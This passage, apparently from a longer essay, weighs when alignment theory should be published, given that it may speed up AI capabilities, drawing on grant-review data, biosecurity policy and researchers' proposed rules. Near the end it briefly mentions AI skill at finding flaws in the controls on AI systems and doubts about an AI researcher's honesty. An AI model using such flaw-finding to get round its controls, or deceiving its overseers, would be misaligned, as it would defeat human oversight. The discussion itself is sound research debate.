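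Lindner and Nakamura, who worked at the NIH centre that runs the reviews, argue in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* (2015) that funded grants can't provide a fair test of the scores. They point out that the NIH mostly funds proposals within a narrow range of scores and doesn't choose the exceptions at random. Its staff also ask applicants to fix problems that reviewers found. If a panel spots a serious flaw and the applicant corrects it, the grant may succeed because the review was good, yet its success will count as evidence against the score.

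A panel judging alignment theory would mostly be comparing competent papers, few of them obviously dangerous. Grant reviewers did worst in this middle range. The panel would also have to judge whether a theorem will speed up training, which a good theorem doesn't necessarily do, whereas the NIH panels scored scientific merit.

### When nearly every result is harmless

Even a fairly accurate judge will raise many false alarms if spillover is rare. Suppose 1 result in 100 spills over, and a judge is right 80 percent of the time both about results that will spill over and about results that won't. Out of 1,000 results, the judge would correctly flag 8 of the 10 that spill over and wrongly flag 198 of the 990 that don't.

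| | Spills over | Doesn't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as dangerous | 8 | 198 | 206 |
| Called harmless | 2 | 792 | 794 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Only 8 of the 206 flagged results, or about 4 percent, spill over. A flagged result is still about fifteen times as likely to spill over as one the judge called harmless. But if MIRI had used such a judge to decide what to withhold, it would have kept about 25 harmless results private for each one that would have spilled over. For half of the flagged results to spill over, the judge would have to classify 99.2 percent of harmless results correctly.

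If 1 in 100 results is a spillover, a judge who called every result harmless would be right 99 percent of the time, so overall accuracy is a poor way to choose a judge. Researchers need to know how often the judge catches the dangerous results, which are scarce. If they tested the judge on ten known spillovers and it caught eight, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44 to 97 percent. Narrowing that range to about eight points either way would take around 100 spillovers. To find that many, researchers would have to follow about 10,000 results for long enough to see which ones sped up capabilities. The scorers would also have to agree on what counts as a spillover, which was hard even for H3.

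Wen and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing ideas in pairs, where one idea always had to win. Masclans and colleagues avoided it during training by using equal numbers of papers that were and weren't cited by renewed patents, although such patents cited only about 5 percent of the full collection. Neither method produces more examples of alignment theory that spilled over into capabilities.

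### What biologists can reasonably anticipate

Biologists already have to make such predictions about dual-use research, which has a good purpose but which somebody could misuse. A method for making a virus spread more easily between laboratory animals, for example, might help scientists prepare for a pandemic or help somebody start one. Since 2012, US policy has singled out research that, on current understanding, "can be reasonably anticipated" to provide knowledge or products that people could misapply to cause serious harm. Under the government's 2024 policy, an outcome meets this standard if experts in the field expect it with a non-trivial likelihood, even if they aren't confident of it. An outcome that is technically possible but highly unlikely doesn't count.

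The standard covers only what current experts can foresee, so it would have applied to the French neutron count of 1939 but not to number theory in 1940. Reviewers also have to decide what "non-trivial" means, and they could reasonably disagree about whether the 4 percent chance in the example above qualifies.

In July 2026 the White House published a stricter policy for research that the federal government funds. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site, describes the main changes:

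- The government will no longer fund seven kinds of experiment, including work that may help a pathogen spread or evade the immune system.
- The policy seems to cover all pathogens, not a fixed list.
- Researchers and universities must identify any work that might produce a seriously harmful agent, and assess its risks and benefits before applying for money.
- An independent board will review such projects, which funding agencies used to review themselves.

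Agencies had 120 days, until late November, to issue detailed guidance. Some of the bans take little foresight to apply, because a reviewer can tell whether a team plans to revive an extinct virus or build "mirror life" (microbes made from mirror-image versions of natural molecules). But to decide whether an experiment may help a pathogen spread, a reviewer still has to predict its result.

SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter rules fear the new rules' vague wording will make it less clear what the government will fund. One of them, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, told reporters that the policy could be too lax or too strict in practice. About half of the 40 projects that the government suspended in 2025 concern tuberculosis, which critics say spreads slowly and is treatable.

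There is little evidence on how consistently reviewers apply the standard, and nobody seems to have published a test in which separate boards judged the same proposals independently. In the best-known case, the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which had proposed the "reasonably anticipated" wording, recommended in December 2011 withholding details of two experiments that made bird flu spread between ferrets. In March 2012, after seeing revised papers and new information, its members unanimously supported publishing one and voted 12 to 6 to publish the other. The new information may justify the reversal, but the split vote shows that experts with the same documents disagreed. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* notes that grant reviewers also often disagree about the same proposal.

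Reviewers of alignment theory would probably disagree more than biologists, who know which properties make a pathogen dangerous and can measure some of them in animals. Reviewers could at least ask whether a theoretical result about trained networks suggests a more efficient way to reduce the loss, but they have no comparable property to look for in theorems about idealised reasoners.

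## Rules for publishing when the effect cannot be predicted

Theorists still have to decide what to publish, even if no panel or model can predict which theorems will help capabilities. MIRI chose to keep results private by default. Other researchers have proposed more open rules, which replace the forecast with a question that seems easier, such as how many engineers will read a paper or how much time might be lost by publishing it.

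### Relying on being ignored

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who works on abstraction, assumes that by default nobody cares about new research. Wentworth puts the median number of people who make any effort to use a given result at zero. On this view, alignment theory has rarely advanced capabilities mainly because people ignore it, and most theorists should rely on that neglect instead of secrecy.

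Engineers ignore theory because of the theory-practice gap, the work and insight needed to turn an idea into something that works. Crossing it takes months at least, and often a second idea or some other missing piece. Most ideas that sound good to intelligent people fail in practice, so engineers sensibly wait until somebody shows them one that works. A striking demonstration or a famous author gets their attention. Wentworth concludes that theorists who have neither can publish freely, as long as the result wouldn't directly and immediately advance capabilities by a lot.

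Some historical cases fit this account. Engineers neglected Gallager's codes for three decades, until turbo codes showed how well repeated guessing could work. Muon spread after it set a record in a public contest. The induction heads paper fits less well because it influenced H3 within ten months without demonstrating a better model, although Anthropic's reputation may have helped.

Theorists who count on their papers being ignored have to stay obscure. If one of them publishes twenty papers that go unnoticed and then a demonstration that becomes famous, readers will go back to the earlier papers. Wentworth accepts that such a theorist may have to keep the demonstration secret.

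Another alignment researcher, Steven Byrnes, worried about the few pioneers looking for the next big idea, not the many engineers who follow whatever is popular. He compared such a pioneer to someone trying to build the first rocket, who will search the obscure literature on heat-resistant tiles while everyone else builds faster trains. This persuaded Wentworth, who realised that so few people had worked on abstraction that a pioneer interested in it would probably find Wentworth's papers, and could see their value within days without any demonstration. Muon also supports Byrnes's argument, because its theory had to reach only one reader, Keller Jordan.

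Byrnes's ideal rule was to work out the whole route to AGI, tell nobody, and then withhold everything on that route. Byrnes admitted that this would be hard to do. Anyone who could do it could already predict which work would speed up capabilities, and the other rules are meant for people who can't make that prediction.

A second theorist thought that relying on neglect was self-defeating. If nobody notices a result, nobody who builds AGI will use it to make AGI safe. Neglect also makes it harder to recruit talented people, who want recognition. Wentworth replied that people seriously trying to solve alignment know which questions to ask, so they can find obscure work that ordinary engineers overlook. But Byrnes's pioneers also know what to look for, so obscurity doesn't do much to hide work from them that alignment researchers can find. It will do even less as AI systems read more of the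 literature for engineers.

Outsiders may also stop neglecting a theorist's work just when it becomes dangerous. A theorist could publish 95 percent of the insights behind a major advance, each apparently harmless, and notice the danger only on reaching the last 5 percent. By then somebody else could supply the rest. Wentworth guessed that publishing 95 percent of the insights would shorten the average time until outsiders used them by about 10 percent, and that publishing all of them without a demonstration would shorten it by about 20 percent. If outsiders would otherwise have needed ten years, they would use the insights one or two years sooner.

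Wentworth conceded part of the objection. He agreed that theory deep enough to help alignment is also the most likely to help capabilities, so theorists will tend to regret publishing the work that turns out to matter.

### Keeping some results private

Wentworth's rule is not to publish a result that would directly advance capabilities, and perhaps not to share it with anyone, because even a handful of users might produce the demonstration that makes it spread. Protection against government spies is necessary only if an adversary is likely to be interested and could get a very large gain with almost no further work. Wentworth expects most secrecy to last only until the theorist has tested the idea on a small problem, which can rule out an immediate use but not a later one.

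Conjecture adopted a formal policy that classifies each project as secret (results go to named individuals), private (a limited group) or public (everyone). A policy like this requires someone to decide how widely to share each project's results, but that person still has to guess what effect the results might have.

Some theorists publish their mathematics and withhold only their opinions about how to build stronger systems. In *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy*, Petillo asked Kosoy, who developed infra-Bayesianism, what might follow language models. Petillo had suggested reinforcement learning, and Kosoy began to offer an alternative but stopped, saying that this was "not good information to have out there". Withholding these opinions barely hinders Kosoy's research program, which doesn't depend on them, but it also offers little protection if developers are already considering the same options.

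Nate Soares supports interpretability research and thinks that closing it now would hinder a field that needs to grow. But if interpretability becomes good enough to make a real difference to safety, Soares expects researchers to come across serious capability improvements first, and thinks they should start working privately before they find any. They could share results within a network of people from different organisations who had promised not to use them to advance capabilities. Soares also thinks it is much more important to stop companies from publishing direct capabilities research.

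It is hard to tell when a field should stop publishing openly. Soares guessed that interpretability was not yet close to insights that would speed up capabilities, but Fu and colleagues had already used an interpretability insight to help design the H3 language model. A sudden stop can also reveal that the work has become sensitive, as it did when Flerov noticed the missing papers on nuclear fission and wrote to Stalin. One half-serious suggestion is to keep publishing under the same names but let the papers become useless.

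Who decides also matters. Suppose ten people independently have the same dangerous idea, and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe. If any of them may publish, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. This is the unilateralist's curse, the tendency for the least cautious member of a group to decide for everyone. Wentworth thinks the curse matters less than it seems, because an idea that many people have had won't stay secret for long.

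One proposed remedy is that researchers shouldn't pass on a colleague's result if anyone else in the field considers it dangerous. A critic objected that some people think nearly everything is dangerous. Even if each of ten reviewers had only a 10 percent chance of wrongly objecting to a harmless result, at least one would block it 65 percent of the time. A majority vote would block a harmless result or release a dangerous one in far less than 1 percent of cases, provided the reviewers don't share the same errors and usually judge correctly, which Wen and colleagues' expert panels didn't.

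### The ratio rule

Another rule is to publish work that contributes more alignment per unit of capability than other research does. A participant in the discussion of Wentworth's argument used a simple model to work out when this helps.

Suppose that powerful AI arrives once the world has produced *C* more units of capability, and that it is safe only if the world has also produced *A* units of alignment by then. Everyone else produces *R* units of alignment for each unit of capability. Without a particular paper, the world will have *R* × *C* units of alignment when powerful AI arrives. If the paper adds *a* units of alignment and *c* units of capability, everyone else has to supply only *C* − *c* units of capability, so the total becomes

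*R* × (*C* − *c*) + *a* = *R* × *C* + (*a* − *R* × *c*)

The paper helps if *a*/*c* is greater than *R*. Here are the results when *C* is 1,000 and *R* is 0.1.

| Capability added by the paper | Alignment added by the paper | Total alignment when powerful AI arrives |
|---|---|---|
| No paper | No paper | 100 |
| 2 | 1 | 100.8 |
| 10 | 1 | 100 |
| 20 | 1 | 99 |

The paper in the second row makes the difference between safe and unsafe AI if safety requires between 100 and 100.8 units of alignment. If safety requires 90 units, AI would be safe without the paper, and if it requires 150, AI would be unsafe even with it. If every requirement between 50 and 150 is equally likely, the paper raises the chance of safe AI by 0.8 percentage points.

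The ratio shows whether a paper helps, but not which of two papers helps more. Christiano gave the example of one project that yields 1 unit of safety and no capability, and another that yields 10 units of safety and 1 of capability. The first has an infinite ratio, but by the formula it adds only 1 unit while the second adds 10 − *R*, so the second is better when *R* is below 9.

Almost anything passes this test if *R* counts all research. Engineers who design faster chips produce capability and hardly any alignment, which makes the average very low. One participant in the discussion rejected the rule as it stood, because following it isn't enough to avoid disaster, but didn't know how to improve it. A stricter test, suggested later, is whether a paper completes a larger fraction of the remaining alignment work than of the remaining capability work. If all research passed that test, alignment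 would be finished first. In the example, if *A* is 200, the stricter test requires a ratio above 0.2, while the average rule requires only 0.1.

When the world is close to the boundary between success and failure, *A* approximately equals *R* × *C*, and the two tests agree. They disagree when the world is heading for failure by a wide margin. A paper with a ratio of 0.15 then helps slightly, but not enough to prevent failure. A pessimist might put more hope in something outside the model, such as an international agreement to stop, and oppose anything that shortens the time left to reach one.

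The model also treats research as a quantity that can be added up, so that one alignment result can replace another. But logical induction and RLHF are hard to put on one scale, let alone to compare with a faster chip. The model doesn't include time either, so its answer would be the same whether the research took five years or fifty.

### Work that has to be done in order

Soares rejects the argument that research is good as long as it advances alignment more than capabilities, because some alignment work can't be hurried. Soares imagines that aligning AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be split among many people, so that 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 consist of four projects that each take 25 years, however many people help.

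The slow work takes 25 years, so there is just enough time if AGI is 26 years away. If somebody completes all 900 person-years of the quick work but brings AGI forward by two years, that is probably a very good trade by the ratio rule. But AGI then arrives after 24 years, one year before the slow work is finished.

Soares considers studying the behaviour of existing systems quick, since many people can make observations at once. Theory is usually slow because researchers may have to work with a flawed set of concepts for years before a younger generation has enough technical skill to replace it. Soares thinks alignment might need several such rounds.

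The disagreement is clearer when both effects are measured in time. A contributor to *People are currently predictably too worried about misuse risks* suggests comparing how much a piece of work changes the time until alignment with how much it changes the time until catastrophe. In Soares's example, finishing the quick work brings catastrophe forward by two years but doesn't bring alignment forward at all, because the slow work determines when alignment is reached. The contributor adds that people seldom make such estimates and mostly go by "vibes".

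Losing two years is decisive under Soares's numbers, but not under some others. If the slow work takes 15 years, it still finishes well before AGI arrives after 24 years. If it takes 40, alignment would have been late even without the loss. Someone who thinks every length from 0 to 50 years is equally likely should expect the loss of two years to lower the chance of success by 4 percentage points, which is serious but doesn't make failure certain.

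Some researchers doubt that the slow work can proceed independently of capabilities. *Confused why a “capabilities research is good for alignment progress” position*, a forum post, argues that deep learning helped alignment researchers by letting them begin to study language models. If the deep learning revolution had started later and gone faster, they would have had less time to do so. A similar argument is that alignment will attract many more researchers once dangerous systems are close. Soares replied that they would help with the quick work but couldn't compress 25 years of the slow work into five.

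Both could be right about different kinds of theory. People can study idealised reasoners for decades without a powerful model, so faster capabilities progress leaves them less time and does little to help their work. Theorists who study trained networks need networks worth studying, so faster progress may help them more.

The argument about slow work also counts against secrecy. If one theorist withholds a result for five years and another needs it for the next step, the slow work takes five years longer. Secrecy avoids this delay only if a single group can do every step itself. One defender of private research thinks this is realistic, because solving alignment may be more like a large engineering project, such as writing a compiler, than like mapping a whole field. MIRI attempted this with its private project of 2017, which failed.

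### How much do safety researchers speed things up?

Christiano thinks researchers worry too much about ordinary papers. Christiano estimates that if 10 percent of AI researchers worked on safety without worrying about helping capabilities, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1 percent. Even 10 percent more people working directly on capabilities might speed up progress by only 3 percent, because researchers get in each other's way and progress also depends on computing power. Safety researchers would add less because they aren't trying to speed anything up.

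A 1 percent speedup over ten years is about five weeks, and each safety researcher accounts for only a small part of that. A theorist who delays a useful paper by a year to avoid that small part is probably making a mistake. Christiano called the estimate a rough starting point, which people should adjust when they know the facts of a particular case.

The reply argued that safety researchers have unusually valuable ideas, citing Christiano's own early work on human feedback. It also predicted that interpretability would inspire better architectures, giving H3 as an example. Christiano answered that capabilities researchers have plenty of clever ideas too, and that the field has consistently overvalued cleverness and undervalued simply building larger models. Christiano thinks helping to build GPT-3 probably did speed up AI, but that safety researchers did this deliberately, not as a by-product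 of their work.

The estimate is plausible for the average researcher, but the harm from spillover may come mostly from a few results. A theorist who seems to have found a much better way to train networks therefore can't rely on the average, though one with an ordinary idea can. Another researcher once argued that alignment was too small a field to affect capabilities even if its researchers tried, but later withdrew the argument because it assumes that they won't discover anything very important.

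Christiano would apply the restriction later, when a company decides whether to release a product. On this view, companies should hold back products that attract a rush of investment, but researchers can keep solving the problems that make such products possible. For example, Anthropic trained a conversational system much like ChatGPT and used it for research without publicity, although a public demonstration could have helped it raise money. Wentworth and Christiano therefore both treat a demonstration as more dangerous than the idea behind it. However, this rule is limited because researchers rarely control the release.

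### Measuring general capabilities

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, co-written by Dan Hendrycks, argues against relying on researchers' private estimates of harm and benefit, because intuitions about deep learning are so unreliable that "trust me" is not an acceptable standard. It recommends that safety researchers avoid improving general capabilities, such as prediction, reasoning, planning and efficiency. To check this, they should test a new method on a safety task and on general tasks, and prefer methods that improve performance only on the safety task.

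For example, a vision system's score on ImageNet, a test of recognising what is in a photograph, predicts how well the system will do at many other tasks. Training a system to resist deliberately misleading images lowers its ImageNet score, so by this standard the training is safety work. If such training ever became the best way to raise ImageNet scores, capabilities researchers would take it up, and Hendrycks thinks safety researchers should then work on something else.

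Measurement can also help people choose narrower goals. Making a model truthful combines three aims: having accurate beliefs, expressing the right amount of confidence, and reporting what it believes. Hendrycks counts the first as a capability and the other two as safety.

Christiano objected that honesty also has commercial value, because a model that confidently states falsehoods is hard to sell. Hendrycks agreed that safety makes products more valuable, but thought the effect was very small compared with that of direct work on capabilities. They were partly using different definitions of "capabilities". A comment on *Alignment and capabilities* points out that if the word means anything that makes AI more useful, alignment research is capabilities research, though a very small part of it compared with better chips and programming tools.

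Researchers can also check the safety tests themselves. Ren and colleagues (2024) combine many models' scores on many tests into one general score for each model, chosen to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. They then check how closely scores on a safety test follow the general score. In this invented example, five models are ranked from 1 (worst) to 5 (best).

| Model | General score | Safety test X | Safety test Y |
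|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 4 |

The correlation between the ranks is 0.9 for test X and 0.3 for test Y. Progress on X may only reflect general gains in capability, so a researcher who wants to improve safety separately from capability should prefer Y.

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) builds this correlation into a model for funding alignment research. A matchmaker helps AI developers share data and computing power, charges them a fee for the resulting speedup and spends the money on alignment. If the correlation is 0.3, then 30 percent of the money effectively goes into speeding up capabilities. Above a critical correlation, the scheme no longer makes the race safer, even if the matchmaker arranges more deals. Kapelko concludes that finding research that doesn't accelerate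 the race is a bigger concern for such a fund than raising its first money.

The correlation between test X and the general score doesn't show whether a particular method of improving X also improves capabilities. Larger models tend to do better at most things, so the two scores could rise together even if the method did nothing for capabilities. To find out, someone has to train the same model with and without the method, as Hendrycks suggests.

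Even then, the result depends on which tests go into the general score. A score based on the academic tests that InstructGPT did worse on would have made RLHF look harmless. Hendrycks counts helpfulness and following clear instructions as general capabilities, and a score that included them would have shown the spillover in 2022.

The induction heads paper changed no model's score, so none of these measurements would have flagged it. Hendrycks considered interpretability reliably beneficial, on the grounds that it had not made any leading model more accurate.

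### When the spillover is the point

Some alignment researchers want their methods to improve capabilities, because developers will build an aligned system without being forced to if it is also the best system. The "alignment tax" is the performance or money developers give up to make a system aligned. *The case for a negative alignment tax* quotes a 2022 paper in which Anthropic reported that training with human feedback made its large models more capable, while models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters lost some ability.

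According to a comment on *The case for a negative alignment tax*, this argument holds only if the method is good enough to draw developers away from others that would bring similar gains without the alignment benefits. RLHF did this for a time. But for mathematics and programming, developers now often use automatic checks instead, rewarding correct answers whether or not people would approve of how the model found them. A negative tax may therefore last only until somebody invents a better method.

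In 2026 researchers disagreed about a more direct plan, which was to make AI systems better at the skills alignment research needs most. Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny had argued that before people can safely hand alignment research to AI, the systems must be both trustworthy and good at messy conceptual problems. Wei Dai had suggested improving AI's strategic competence so that AI might help arrange a pause, but warned that this could also make things worse.

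A critic of these plans argued that capabilities research needs the same skills. AI systems are bad at judging ideas when nobody can check the answer, and this slows the design of new architectures as much as it slows alignment. Techniques also spread, as chain-of-thought prompting did when developers began to train models to reason at length. The critic expected trust to be the bigger obstacle, since an AI that is a brilliant researcher is of little use if nobody knows whether it is honest. Faster progress would also leave less time for everything else, including political work, which better AI speeds up much less than it speeds up AI research.

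One defender replied that training on one subject usually improves others only a little. If a speaker of Ainu, which has very few living speakers, compiled training texts in the language, models could become much better at debating in Ainu without becoming better at debating in English. Similarly, training on good philosophical arguments might improve a model's philosophy but do little for its engineering. Companies are also working so hard on general abilities that outsiders can hardly speed them up. The defender worried more about abilities that nobody is trying to train, such as finding flaws in the controls on an AI system, because a small effort there could make a large difference.

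The critic finds part of this inconsistent, because if the skills that alignment needs are easy to improve and overlap with capabilities, then easy improvements in capabilities must remain too. The defender avoids the contradiction by denying that the overlap is large. Mule and colleagues' experiment gives the critic some support, since their model's training on language tasks carried over to other areas. But all those areas were within AI research, so they were closer to each other than philosophy is to engineering.

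Both sides accepted that new training techniques tend to work across subjects, so collections of texts look safer to publish than the techniques for training on them. The critic also said that examples of a narrow skill improving without a more general mechanism would count against their view. Researchers could look for such an example by training two copies of a model, one with extra philosophical arguments, and comparing them on philosophy and on AI research tasks. The experiment would take weeks and would measure the overlap the two sides were guessing at.
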